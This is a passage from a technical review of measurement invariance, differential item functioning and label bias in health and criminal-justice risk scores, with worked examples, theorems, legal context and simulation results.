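| All three are sound | −0.1 | 0, 0, 0 | −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 |

In the first pair, an analyst would notice that something is wrong with either cost or the other two indicators. In the second pair, the indicators agree and pass a test of scalar invariance, but the model estimates that group B is slightly healthier than group A when it is considerably sicker. Passing the test is therefore not evidence against a bias that the indicators share.

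Adding more indicators does not help either, because if every indicator has a shortfall of 0.6, so does their average. The problem gets slightly worse, because averaging reduces random error, so the scores vary less and the same shortfall is larger relative to their spread. If each indicator has an error variance of 1 and illness has a standard deviation of 1 within each group, the shortfall rises from 0.42 standard deviations of the Bartlett score with one indicator to 0.52 with three and almost 0.60 with a hundred.

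The same problem arises when the biases differ. If the three shifts were −0.4, −0.6 and −0.8, we could estimate the differences of 0.2 between them from the data, but not their average of −0.6. Wallin and Huang show that a similar ambiguity affects the scale when loadings can differ between groups. If all the loadings in group B were half those in group A, the data would look the same as if illness varied half as much in group B.

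Poor access to care is a practical example of shared bias, because fewer appointments mean fewer diagnoses, fewer tests and lower costs. Chiang, Shanmugam and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Disease Progression Models That Capture Health Disparities*, cite research finding that some groups of patients start care only when their disease is more severe, and that some see clinicians less often than others at the same severity. If a measurement model uses cost, diagnoses and number of tests as indicators, all three share this bias.

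Access also varies within each group, which can distort how patients in the same group are ranked. Borsboom makes this point about education, which affects some answers on the cognitive test. Spanish speakers with little schooling will score below equally able Spanish speakers with more. A Black patient with poor access may similarly rank below an equally sick Black patient with good access. Correcting the average for Black patients would not close the gap between those two.

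### What can break the tie

Something other than the indicators' distribution has to fix the zero point. The most common choice is an anchor indicator, which the analyst assumes to have no DIF. Setting its δ_j to zero forces the shift c to be zero too. The data then determine the group difference and the other biases.

The estimated shifts depend on the assumption that the anchor question is unbiased. Wallin and Huang give an example with five questions, all with loadings of 1, whose true shifts are 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8. If the analyst picks the fifth as the anchor, the estimated shifts become −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 0, and the estimated average of the group rises by 0.8. The model fits equally well, but the three unbiased questions now look badly biased and the most biased one looks unbiased. Using several anchors is safer because a biased anchor will conflict with the unbiased ones,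 although anchors that share the same bias will not conflict with each other.

For hospital data, a good anchor would be something measured in the same way for everyone, such as a blood test given to a whole sample whether or not they had sought care. Blood pressure from routine records is a weaker choice because it also depends on visits. Chiang and colleagues make a related assumption in their model of heart failure, that a given severity produces the same recorded features in every group. They let groups differ in how sick they are at the first visit, how fast they get worse and how often they come in. They note that the data could not determine their model without this assumption.

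When nobody can name a trustworthy anchor, the analyst can assume that most indicators are unbiased without saying which. Chen and colleagues turn this into a precise rule. Among all the equally well-fitting versions of the model, they choose the one in which the absolute values of the shifts have the smallest sum. In practice they fit the model with an arbitrary anchor, then find the c that minimises

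Σ |δ_j − λ_j c|

and subtract λ_j c from each shift. With equal loadings, the best c is simply the median of the shifts. In Wallin and Huang's example, the median of the five true shifts is 0, so the rule recovers the truth.

Chen and colleagues prove that the estimates converge on the true values if the true shifts have the smallest sum of this kind. This holds with equal loadings if more than half of the indicators are unbiased. If the largest loading is twice the smallest, more than two thirds is enough. Fewer unbiased indicators are enough if the biased ones are balanced between running high and running low. The method also gives valid confidence intervals for each shift. Older methods that pick anchors by repeated testing, or that use a penalty to set small shifts to zero, generally don't, because they use the same data to choose the anchors and to test the remaining indicators.

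The assumption suits exams better than hospital records. Chen and colleagues defend it partly by pointing to educational testing, where experts review the few questions flagged for DIF and revise or remove them. Hospital bills, however, are not designed to measure illness. If cost and diagnoses both run 0.6 low for group B while blood pressure is accurate, the recorded gaps are −0.1, −0.1 and 0.5. The median is −0.1, so the rule would flag blood pressure, the only accurate indicator, as biased. A developer could also change the result by adding several more measures of spending, since each would count as a separate indicator.

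Other rules make different assumptions about the pattern of bias. One requires the shifts to average zero, and a common Bayesian approach gives each shift a prior centred on zero. If only cost is biased, and the recorded gaps are −0.1 for cost and 0.5 for each of the other two indicators, the median rule estimates the true difference as 0.5. The estimate is 0.3 if the shifts must average zero, and −0.1 if cost is the anchor. All three fit the data equally well. Wallin and Huang recommend reporting this kind of disagreement rather than choosing the model with the best fit statistic.

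Research since 2023 has extended these methods to harder cases, but they still need such an assumption. In *DIF Analysis with Unknown Groups and Anchor Items*, Wallin, Chen and Moustaki (2023) simultaneously estimate which people belong to the affected group and which indicators are biased, again assuming that few indicators are biased. Wallin and Huang describe a 2026 model by Ren and colleagues for combinations of characteristics, such as language and gender. The model helps with combinations that have few members by pulling their estimates towards what each characteristic predicts separately.

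*A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing* (Padgett, 2026) proposes a test for DIF in a single question that works by penalising differences between groups. Applied to a question about happiness asked in many countries, the test flagged Indonesia. Padgett acknowledges that Indonesians may be happier or may tend to give higher answers, and that one question can't distinguish between these explanations.

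Wallin and Huang cite a 2026 study by Molenaar and Feskens that tested whether differences in response time could account for failures of invariance. Appointment records might help account for such failures in hospital indicators. However, Wallin and Huang caution that this kind of adjustment can shrink DIF without explaining it. They also list bias that is widespread or mostly in one direction as an unresolved problem for methods without anchors. Poor access to care produces this kind of bias.

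A third way to break the tie is to use outside knowledge of how often each record misses the condition. An indicator with a known bias works as well as one with no bias, because either fixes the zero point. Suppose the recorded gap in diagnoses is −0.1 and earlier studies suggest that diagnoses run 0.6 low for group B. The true difference is then 0.5. If the studies only narrow the shortfall to between 0.4 and 0.8, the true difference is between 0.3 and 0.7, so group B is sicker across the whole range. Mikhaeil and colleagues recommend this sort of sensitivity analysis when knowledge is limited and strong priors when it is good. Their diabetes model uses strong priors that draw on public health research about undiagnosed cases.

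Detection rates may not hold outside the places and years in which researchers measured them. Lewis and Torgerson (2012) stress in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* that a test's accuracy depends on the population. A rate from a national survey could therefore be wrong for one hospital's insured patients.

The most convincing option is to measure illness directly in a random sample of patients, for instance with a full examination. The sample may not need to be large. If an indicator has an error variance of 1 and the examination measures illness exactly, 200 patients from each group would give a standard error of about 0.1 for that indicator's shift, which would make a bias of 0.6 easy to detect. The examination has to be equally accurate in both groups, and the patients who attend have to be representative. If the sickest members of group B are the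 least likely to attend, the barrier that biased the records will also bias the sample.

### Two tests in two populations

Medical statisticians have a method that seems to manage without any of these. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to estimate the accuracy of two imperfect yes-or-no tests without knowing who has the disease. Let π be the prevalence, the share of a population with the disease. Let Se and Sp be the sensitivity and specificity of each test. The chance that someone tests positive on both is

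π Se₁ Se₂ + (1 − π)(1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂)

The other three combinations of results have similar formulas. Because the four frequencies add up to 1, only three are independent, but there are five unknowns: the prevalence, two sensitivities and two specificities. A second population in which the tests are equally accurate adds three more independent frequencies and only one more unknown, its own prevalence. With six independent frequencies and six unknowns, the equations have two solutions, which are the same except that the sick and the healthy are swapped. The analyst picks the one in which the tests are better than guessing.

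Hui and Walter applied the method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, using data on 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a study at a state sanatorium. It estimated prevalences of 2.7% in the first group and 71.7% in the second, and that the two tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. These error rates are close to the 3.0% and 3.3% that the tests missed among 362 patients whose tuberculosis laboratory culture had proven.

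The method assumes that prevalence differs between the two populations, that the tests are conditionally independent, and that each test is equally accurate in both populations. Lewis and Torgerson warn that the method can perform very poorly when the prevalences are similar. Estimating the six unknowns uses all six frequencies, which leaves no information to check these assumptions.

Hui and Walter suggested that the two populations might be males and females, or different age groups. But when the populations are the protected groups in a fairness analysis, whether the tests are equally accurate in both is the point in dispute. Suppose 30% of group A and 20% of group B are ill, and neither of two tests ever gives a false positive. Each test catches 80% of cases in group A and 60% in group B, independently of the other. Solving Hui and Walter's equations, which assume equal accuracy, gives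 prevalences of 21% in group A and 8% in group B, with a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 5% for each test. This solution fits the data perfectly, but it overstates the tests' sensitivity in both groups and understates illness in group B by more than half.

Researchers therefore have to use their knowledge of the tests to argue that the tests are equally accurate in each group. *Latent class evaluation of the performance of serological tests*, a study of the bacterial disease brucellosis in Tanzanian livestock, argues this on the grounds that the two populations had largely the same breeds and that laboratories used the same protocols and reagents. That argument is reasonable for blood tests on cattle, but it is hard to make for diagnoses in groups with different access to doctors.

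*Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) shows how far off the estimates can be. It applied the method to two machine-learning classifiers of breast tumours. The estimated prevalences were 82% and 4%, against true values of 64% and 12%, so the method exaggerated the difference between the populations. Equal accuracy and conditional independence were both doubtful here, because the populations were clusters of similar tumours and the two classifiers were trained on the same data.

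A third test seems to remove the need to assume equal accuracy across groups. Three tests in one population have seven independent frequencies and seven unknowns, so an analyst can estimate separate sensitivities for each group. The proof about shared bias seems not to apply here, because the latent variable has only two values, ill and healthy, and cannot shift along a scale. However, the analysis relies more heavily on conditional independence, which now requires that all sick people in a group have the same chance of testing positive and that the tests miss cases independently.

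The conditional independence assumption often fails. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives the example of tests that all detect severe cases more easily than mild ones. In the simulations in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, wrongly assuming conditional independence biased the accuracy estimates, but was still much better than treating one imperfect test as perfect.

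When some ill people lack access to care, the assumption fails and the tests again share a bias. Suppose 30% of group B are ill, but a fifth of them never see a doctor and so have no positive result on any of three tests. Each test detects 80% of the other ill people, independently of the other tests. There are no false positives, so the ill people who never see a doctor have the same records as healthy people. The three-test model fits the data exactly, but it estimates each test's sensitivity as 80% and the prevalence as 24% instead of 30%.

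## Why equally good measurement can still give groups unequal error rates

Suppose a hospital solved all these problems, so that its score worked the same way for every group. Two equally sick patients would then have the same chance of a place, regardless of group. The score could still miss a larger share of the sick in one group than in the other, because severe cases may be more common among the sick in one group.

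Suppose people have low, middle or high need, and those with middle or high need count as needing care. In both group A and group B, the score flags people with probability 0.1 if their need is low, 0.4 if it is middle and 0.9 if it is high. Each group has 1,000 members, of whom 400 need care. Half of those 400 have high need in group A, but only 20% do in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
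| Low need | 60 flagged of 600 | 60 flagged of 600 |
| Middle need | 80 flagged of 200 | 128 flagged of 320 |
| High need | 180 flagged of 200 | 72 flagged of 80 |
| Sensitivity | 260 of 400, or 0.65 | 200 of 400, or 0.50 |
| Share of flagged people who need care | 260 of 320, or 81% | 200 of 260, or 77% |

Most people in need in group B are middle cases, which the score often misses. To raise B's sensitivity to 0.65 without changing how it flags high cases, the hospital would have to flag 59% of B's middle cases instead of 40%. Someone with middle need in group A would then be less likely to get care than an equally sick person in group B.

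### The theorem and its conditions

Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008) proved in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance* that this happens across a wide class of selection procedures. Several colleagues they asked had expected that a test which works identically for all groups at every level of ability must also have the same error rates in every group.

The theorem assumes that the latent variable η is normally distributed in each group, with the same variance but different means. The score is a linear function of η plus normally distributed error, and strict measurement invariance holds. People whose η exceeds a threshold need care, and the hospital flags everyone whose score exceeds a cut-off, using the same cut-off in both groups.

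Under these conditions, the group with the higher average need has higher sensitivity and higher positive predictive value (the share of flagged people who need care). The group with the lower average need has higher specificity and higher negative predictive value (the share of unflagged people who do not need care).

To see why, consider what happens to sensitivity as a group's mean μ rises. Sensitivity is P(need and flag) divided by P(need). Taking logarithms and differentiating, with σ² as the variance of η, gives

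d log(sensitivity) / dμ = (E[η | need and flag] − E[η | need]) / σ²

The score is more likely to flag sicker people, so the people in need it flags are sicker on average than all people in need. The right-hand side is therefore positive, and sensitivity rises with the mean. The only exception is a perfect score, which flags everyone in need whatever the mean. Similar steps work for the other three rates.

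In Obermeyer and colleagues' data, Black patients were sicker on average than White patients. If the theorem's conditions held there, an unbiased score would flag a larger share of sick Black patients than of sick White patients. Equal sensitivity would then be a sign of bias against Black patients.

Groups usually differ in variance as well as in mean. Borsboom and colleagues gave a result for this case too, but its inequalities for specificity and negative predictive value were reversed. Heesen and Romeijn (2022), in *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited*, corrected them and showed that the result depends on how far each group's mean lies above the threshold for need, measured in that group's standard deviations. If the group with the larger value also has the larger variance, it has the higher sensitivity and positive predictive value. If it has the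 smaller variance, the other group has the higher specificity and negative predictive value. So two groups with different variances might happen to have equal sensitivity or equal specificity, but not both.

Heesen and Romeijn also showed that the theorem holds under far weaker assumptions. The score can be of any kind, as long as the chance of a flag rises with η in the same way in both groups, so the result covers item-response models and even a panel of doctors. The latent variable's distribution only needs to have the same basic shape in both groups and be log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of its density never curves upwards. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions are all log-concave.

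Sensitivity is equal across groups if the upper tail is exponential and the groups differ only in their means, because people above the threshold are then distributed in the same way whatever the mean. Log-concavity excludes heavier tails, such as that of the log-normal distribution, for which the direction of the difference in sensitivity can reverse. Severe illness may well have a heavy tail, so the theorem is more useful for expecting unequal error rates than for predicting which group will have the higher sensitivity.

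Two results from 2017, by Kleinberg and colleagues and by Chouldechova, are better known in machine learning. They show that when the share of people in need differs between groups, an imperfect score cannot have equal sensitivity, equal specificity and equal predictive values all at once. Heesen and Romeijn explain that those results follow from Bayes' rule alone, whereas theirs starts from the stronger requirement of equal treatment at every level of the latent variable. The 2017 results don't apply to the example above, because 40% of each group needs care, but the error rates still differ.

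### How large the differences are

Borsboom and colleagues simulated two equally large groups whose latent means differed by one standard deviation. They selected the top 5% or the top 25% of the combined population and varied the score's reliability (the share of its variance that comes from the latent variable) from 1 to 0.70. For imperfect scores, sensitivity differed between the groups by 5 to 10 percentage points, and this gap changed little as reliability fell. The gap in positive predictive value grew quickly as reliability fell, reaching as much as 20 points. Specificity and negative predictive value differed less, and the differences became serious only when 25% were selected.

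One standard deviation is a big difference between groups, so many real gaps will be smaller. But published reliabilities can make the problem look milder than it is. Borsboom and colleagues point out that reliability is lower among people who resemble each other, as applicants to the same university do. A score that distinguishes well between people in the general population may do much worse among applicants competing for places.

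They recommend improving precision near the cut-off, where it matters most. An examiner could give extra questions to candidates who score close to it, whatever their group. This would reduce the differences in error rates without removing them, and keep the rules the same for everybody. A hospital could likewise order further tests for borderline patients. The extra information has to be good, however. In Obermeyer and colleagues' study, doctors' reviews gave many patients a second look but did not noticeably correct the score's errors.

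### Shrinking scores towards a group average

So far the comparison has been between people with the same need. A doctor with a patient's record in hand faces the reverse problem, which is to work out how great the need probably is. For a record y on the same scale as η, with reliability ρ, in a group with average need κ, the expected need is

(1 − ρ)κ + ρy

The psychologist Truman Kelley published a formula of this kind in 1927. It matches the posterior-mean latent score when the prior mean is the group's average. With a reliability of 0.75, a recorded value of 1 becomes 0.75 in a group averaging 0 and 0.875 in a group averaging 0.5. High need is rarer in the group with the lower average, so a high recorded value there is more often due to error. The table compares the recorded value with the shrunk score in these two groups.

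| | Group averaging 0 | Group averaging 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average record of people whose need is 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average need of people whose record is 1 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| Average shrunk score of people whose need is 1 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| Average need of people whose shrunk score is 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The shrunk score is calibrated by group, unlike the record. But equally sick people from different groups get different shrunk scores on average, which does not happen with the record.

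Risk scores that predict need from last year's data have the same problem, and it is often worse. Suppose need averages 0 in one group and 0.5 in another, and the predictors explain half of the variation in need within each group. Among equally sick people, a calibrated score that includes group membership will then average 0.25 higher in the second group. This difference grows as the predictors explain less of the variation.

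Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, derived the corresponding gap for scores that add up the indicators. If reliability is the same in both groups, the gap in expected need between two people from different groups with the same score is the difference in group averages multiplied by 1 − ρ, here 0.125. If reliability differs, the gap also depends on the score.

Sočan illustrated this with a resilience questionnaire completed by Slovenian adults. People with more education scored 0.34 standard deviations higher on average, and the questionnaire was slightly less reliable for them (0.79 versus 0.84). On a scale from 0 to 40, the gap exceeded 0.2 standard deviations only for scores of 12 or lower. Good reliability therefore makes the problem small for most people, although the lowest scorers may be the people a clinic is trying to find.

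Analysts can also use group averages unintentionally. Lai and Tse (2024), in *Are Factor Scores Measurement Invariant?*, note that when popular packages fit a model to several groups, they usually shrink each person's latent score towards the average of that person's group. In their simulated data, the three indicators worked identically in both groups, but someone with η = −0.5 would still score −0.45 on average in one group and −0.10 in the other.

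Shrinking everyone towards one common average solves this if the loadings and error variances are the same in both groups. But it also shrinks the difference between the groups, which is a problem when the scores serve as training labels. In Lai and Tse's example, the true difference was 0.8. Scores that used group averages gave 0.81, and scores that used a common average gave 0.64. Bartlett scores, which involve no shrinkage, preserve the difference and on average give people with the same need the same score in either group, but they are noisier.

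### Why a check on predictions can mislead

People who audit tests have often looked at predictions rather than measurement. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) traces the practice to Anne Cleary, a researcher at an American testing company. In 1968 she defined a test as biased for a group if a common regression line gives predictions that are consistently too high or too low for the group's members. Her definition is close to calibration by group.

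Kelley's formula shows why an unbiased test will usually fail this check. If an outcome such as college grades reflects the same latent variable as the test, students with the same test score will have higher average grades in the group with the higher latent average. The psychometrician Roger Millsap worked out the conditions in the 1990s, and *A Study of Statistical Power and Type I Errors* (Olivera Aguilar, 2010), a thesis he supervised, summarises them. Under strict invariance, the regression slopes are equal only if the latent variable has the same variance in both groups. Millsap's *Group Differences in Regression Intercepts* (1998) showed that when the slopes are equal, the intercepts differ in the same direction as the latent averages.

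Conversely, if the groups have different latent averages but share a regression line, the measurement must be biased. In the example with averages of 0 and 0.5, the lines would coincide if the record were about 0.17 too low for the group averaging 0. An auditor who checked only the predictions would approve that biased record and reject an accurate one. Borsboom and colleagues give this as one reason to define test bias by measurement rather than prediction.

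Millsap's result applies to Obermeyer and colleagues' data. Black patients averaged more chronic conditions and higher costs than White patients. If both records measured illness without bias, and illness varied equally in the two groups, Black patients would cost more than White patients with the same number of conditions. In fact they cost $1,801 less. A difference in average illness therefore can't explain the shortfall, and at least one of the two records must be biased, though the result does not show which.

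College admissions provide an example with more data. *High-Stakes Testing Case Study* (Culpepper, Aguinis and colleagues, 2019) examined students who entered 176 American colleges between 2006 and 2008. Earlier studies had found that the SAT admission test overpredicts the college grades of ethnic minority students, which looks like bias in their favour. But Culpepper and colleagues found that Black students scored nearly a third of a standard deviation lower on the mathematics section than White students with the same value of the latent variable.

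Allowing for measurement error in the predictors also made about a quarter of the statistically significant differences in regression intercepts nonsignificant. The estimate for mathematics depends on the usual assumption that at least one other indicator is unbiased, but it still shows how a check on predictions and a check on measurement can give opposite results. Millsap and Meredith (1992), in *Inferential conditions in the statistical detection of measurement bias*, had already concluded that studies using only observed measures cannot, in general, establish whether measurement bias is present.

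Millsap proposed testing whether an invariant factor model can account for the differences in intercepts. In Olivera Aguilar's simulations, the standard test of fit had little power to detect a biased predictor when there was only one predictor, and more power when there were two. A non-significant result from a single test score is therefore weak evidence that the score is unbiased.

### Whether to use group averages

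The argument for using group averages is that they make scores more accurate and better calibrated. Suppose the groups averaging 0 and 0.5 are equally large, and the hospital shrinks everyone's record towards the overall average of 0.25. Scores will be 0.06 too high on average in the group averaging 0 and 0.06 too low in the other. If places are scarce, some will go to less needy people as a result. Using each group's own average removes both errors. In related work on disease progression, Chiang and colleagues prove that ignoring differences in severity between groups biases the estimates.

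However, the gain in accuracy for individuals can be tiny. In this example, the average squared error falls only from 0.254 to 0.250. The gain is larger when the groups are further apart or the records are less reliable.

The argument against using group averages in scores is that two people with identical records get different scores because of what other members of their groups are like. Whether this helps or hurts a disadvantaged group depends on the setting. It helps a group with higher average medical need get care. It lowers the scores of able students from a group with a lower average, and it raises the risk scores of defendants from a group with more recorded offending.

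The group averages must also be estimated. If the indicators share a bias that makes group B's estimated average 0.6 too low, shrinking scores towards that average with a reliability of 0.75 lowers every member's score by 0.15, on top of the error already in their own records.

The statistician Howard Wainer, whom Borsboom and colleagues quote, distinguishes measurement from contests. He thinks using group information is acceptable, and perhaps obligatory, when the aim is to diagnose a disease or choose the best course of study for a child. In a contest for a job or a college place, he thinks people with the same score should be treated the same. Borsboom and colleagues tend to agree, but they warn that treating equal scores the same also has drawbacks. If a group has a lower average, more of its accepted members will turn out to be unsuitable, and people who notice the higher dropout rate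 may become prejudiced against the whole group.

A care management programme fits neither category neatly, because it diagnoses need and then rations places. Its managers could use group averages to estimate how many people in each group need care, but leave those averages out when ranking individuals. That would help with planning, but the ranking would still be miscalibrated.

Researchers who studied testing had much the same argument fifty years ago. Hutchinson and Mitchell describe how these researchers proposed a series of fairness criteria between 1966 and 1976, including equal sensitivity, and proved that some were incompatible. Robert Thorndike wrote in 1971 that fairness to individuals and fairness to groups would always conflict. Work on formal criteria largely stopped after 1976 without agreement, partly because several of those involved had concluded that the choice between criteria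 depended on values that statistics could not supply.

### What the law allows

American law is clearest about hiring. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination by employers with at least 15 employees and, under Title VI, by organisations that receive federal funds. In 1991 Congress added a ban on adjusting the scores of employment tests, using different cut-offs or otherwise altering the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress wanted to end race-norming, in which public employment offices reported applicants' scores as percentiles within their own racial group.

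Shrinking employment test scores towards racial averages would almost certainly break this rule, however much it improved accuracy. Giving one biased indicator a separate intercept for each race is harder to judge, because it is meant to make the test measure everyone in the same way but still changes scores according to race.

The constitutional guarantee of equal protection applies to public bodies, including public hospitals and courts. A public body that treats people differently by race must show that the difference in treatment is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The test for treating people differently by sex is less demanding. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against the race-conscious admissions programmes of Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Harvard is private, but the Court held it to the same standard under Title VI because it takes federal money, as most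 American hospitals do.

That ruling was not about medical risk scores, so it is uncertain whether a hospital could legally use racial averages. Boeschoten and colleagues include race when fitting the model and then fix it at one value for everyone. Their approach is probably safer because people with the same predictors get the same score.

European law also regulates access to the data needed to look for bias. The General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, religion and health, unless an exception applies. The EU's AI Act allows developers of high-risk systems to process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it after correcting the bias. A 2026 amendment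 postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems, including the duty to examine training data for bias, until December 2027 at the earliest.

A developer could therefore use ethnicity to test a set of indicators for DIF. But permission to process the data does not by itself make it lawful under anti-discrimination law to give people different scores because of their ethnicity.

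## What simulations show when the true values are known

In a simulation, the researcher generates the true values of the construct, derives flawed records from them, and can then measure each method's error exactly. Real records don't contain the true values, so risk scores can't be checked against them. Simulation results depend heavily on how the researcher chooses to introduce errors into the records.

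### How label error reaches the prediction

Mikhaeil and colleagues begin with linear regression, where algebra can replace the simulation. Let u be the true outcome, x the predictors, and b the coefficients from a regression of u on x. The recorded label is

y = λu + a′x + r

Here λ is the loading, a contains the direct effects of the predictors on the label among people with the same true outcome, and r is noise unrelated to x and u. A regression of y on x gives the coefficients λb + a instead of b. The difference is d = λb + a − b.

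Mikhaeil and colleagues prove that if d is not zero, the prediction error is correlated with the predictors. They also prove that the mean squared error exceeds that of a regression trained on the true values by at least d′E(xx′)d.

On its own, a loading below 1 shrinks every coefficient but leaves the ranking of patients intact. Direct effects can reverse the ranking. Suppose the only predictor is distance from the nearest clinic, measured in standard deviations. People who live further away are slightly sicker (b = 0.2), but at the same level of illness, each unit of distance lowers spending by 0.3. With a loading of λ = 1, regressing spending on distance gives a coefficient of −0.1, so the model ranks remote patients as healthier. It understates their illness by 0.3 for each unit of distance, which raises the mean squared error by 0.09.

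### When an extra predictor hurts

One response is to leave out the troublesome predictor. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a condition under which this helps. They compare two models trained on the same label, one using only x and the other using both x and z. If, among people with the same x, the larger model's predictions are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the true outcome, the smaller model is at least as accurate on that outcome. This is because adding z spreads out the predictions, which increases the squared error unless the extra spread is positively correlated with the true outcome.

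For linear models, this means a developer should drop z if, among people with the same x, its relationships with the label and with the true outcome have opposite signs.

Their simulation applies this to arrests and offending. For past (t = 0) and future (t = 1), it generates

u_t = bx + v_t

y_t = 0.4u_t + 0.4x + noise

where u is offending, y is arrests and x is how heavily the police patrol the person's neighbourhood. The individual parts v_0 and v_1 have a covariance of 0.4, so people who offended more in the past tend to offend more in future. Every variable except v and the noise has mean 0 and variance 1. The second line is the label equation above with λ and a both equal to 0.4.

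Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained one model to predict future arrests from past arrests, and another to predict them from past arrests and neighbourhood. The second model always predicted arrests better, but it predicted offending worse when b was small. The table gives the values their formulas imply for very large samples. The correlations are between policing and true minus predicted offending, so a negative value means predictions are too high where policing is heavy.

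| Effect of neighbourhood on offending (b) | Root mean squared error, arrests only | Same, arrests and neighbourhood | Same, trained on true offending | Correlation with policing, arrests only | Correlation with policing, arrests and neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.989 | 1.068 | 0.985 | −0.09 | −0.37 |
| 0.2 | 0.967 | 1.009 | 0.963 | 0.06 | −0.28 |
| 0.4 | 0.923 | 0.917 | 0.896 | 0.20 | −0.17 |

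Giving everybody the average score would produce an error of exactly 1, so in the first two rows the model with neighbourhood is worse than using the average. Dropping neighbourhood fixes most of this problem, but the smaller model has its own bias, which changes direction as b grows.

The sign rule also misses some cases where dropping a predictor would help. With these settings, the signs are opposite only when b is below about 0.09, but dropping neighbourhood improves accuracy until b reaches about 0.38. A developer who checked the signs at b = 0.2 would find that they agree and might keep a predictor that makes the score worse.

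In a second exercise, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used the real records, including rearrests, of 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large American county between 2013 and 2019. They had to simulate these people's offending, under a range of assumptions about how it differed between heavily policed districts and others. The model without location identified future offenders better if people arrested in heavily policed districts were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and with the same number of past arrests. The model with location did better if they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. The arrest data cannot show which is true.

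They also trained two models to predict medical spending, using a synthetic version of Obermeyer and colleagues' hospital data. One used 150 predictors, and the other used 128, leaving out past costs and demographic variables. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more Black patients and more patients who went on to have at least three chronic conditions. This comparison uses recorded conditions as the outcome, and these may have some label bias of their own.

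### A measurement model of arrests

Dropping a predictor discards any information it carries about the true value. In the arrest simulation, Mikhaeil and colleagues kept neighbourhood as a predictor and modelled its influence on offending separately from its influence on arrests. Their model was almost as accurate as a regression trained on true offending, whatever the value of b. Its errors were also uncorrelated with policing. When they removed neighbourhood from the model, accuracy fell only slightly, but the errors became correlated with policing again.

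This result is impressive, but the simulation conditions strongly favoured the model. Mikhaeil and colleagues gave it the same equations that had generated the data, treated the variance of offending as known, and centred the priors for b and λ on their true values, with a standard deviation of only 0.1.

The model needed that help because arrests and neighbourhood determine only three quantities: the total association between policing and arrests, the variance of arrests among people in similar neighbourhoods, and the covariance between their past and future arrests. The total association is λb + a, where a is the direct effect of policing on arrests. If the total is 0.48 and λ is 0.4, the data fit equally well with a = 0.4 and b = 0.2, with a = 0.48 and b = 0, or with a = 0.32 and b = 0.4. This is the same problem of shared bias, with policing in place of group membership and two arrest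 records biased in the same way.

To test the effect of wrong priors, Mikhaeil and colleagues multiplied the assumed value of either b, whose true value was 0.2, or λ, whose true value was 0.4. Getting either wrong made the predictions less accurate, but the correlation between error and policing depended mainly on b.

The algebra shows why. If the developer assumes the value b* instead of b, the predicted offending is

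b*x + k(y_0 − (λb + a)x)

The data determine λb + a correctly, so the part in brackets is a person's past arrests compared with what is normal for the neighbourhood. The number k, which depends on λ, sets how much this part counts. Because this part is unrelated to policing, the predictions rise by b* for each unit of policing, while true offending rises by b. The whole difference between b and b* becomes a bias related to neighbourhood.

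Because the true values are known, we can work out how accurate the prior has to be. Suppose the true effect of neighbourhood on offending, b, is 0.2, and the developer assumes it is zero but gets everything else right. The measurement model then has a root mean squared error of 0.983, and the correlation between its error and policing is 0.20. A regression on past arrests alone does better on both, with 0.967 and 0.06. The measurement model is more accurate than that regression only if the assumed b is within about 0.1 of the truth, and has a lower correlation only if it is within about 0.06. It is more accurate than the regression that includes neighbourhood if the assumed b is within about 0.3.

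It is hard to see where such precise knowledge about crime would come from. Mikhaeil and colleagues acknowledge that the true crime rate cannot be obtained, even though proxies such as self-reported offending exist. They defend the measurement model partly because a developer can vary its assumptions and see how much the predictions change, which is hard to do with ordinary regression. Their diabetes study is a more favourable case because outside research supplies the prior.

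### Pooled and group-specific models

Kraus and Kern used simulations to compare pooled and group-specific measurement models for the outcome and for one of the predictors. Each dataset had 1,000 people. Latent health was half the sum of three earlier health measures, plus latent costs and a small random term. Each of the three health indicators and four cost indicators equalled its latent variable plus an intercept and a little noise.

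Group membership depended on latent costs through a logistic curve that grew steeper over 61 steps. At the first step, the groups were the same. At the last step, with groups of equal size, their average latent costs differed by about 1.4 standard deviations.

They used each type of model to compute latent scores for health and for costs. They then used a LASSO regression to predict latent health from the three earlier measures and the latent cost score, without using group membership.

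In the first simulation, the risk scores were plotted against a health indicator to see whether the two groups' lines coincided. Calibration worsened as the difference in costs grew. Group-specific cost scores led to clearly miscalibrated predictions, while pooled cost scores removed most of the miscalibration, especially when the outcome was pooled too.

The LASSO's choice of predictors followed the same pattern. When the outcome came from a pooled model, the LASSO selected the pooled cost score in all 61 datasets and the group-specific one in 12. When the outcome came from a group-specific model, it selected the group-specific cost score in all 61 and the pooled one in 26. These selections are weak evidence of which score is closer to the truth, because if the outcome no longer contains the difference between the groups, the best predictor doesn't contain it either.

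The second simulation kept the pooled outcome and measured prediction error in each group. The error stayed low with pooled cost scores, no matter how much the groups differed. With group-specific scores, the error rose as the groups differed more, and it rose most for the disadvantaged group when that group made up only about 15% of the sample.

These results come from centring each group's scores separately, which removes a real difference, D, between the groups in what drives health. The regression has a single intercept, which is close to the majority's average. When the minority makes up 15% of the sample, predictions are off by about 0.85D for the minority and 0.15D for the majority. Including group membership as a predictor would have let the regression restore the difference.

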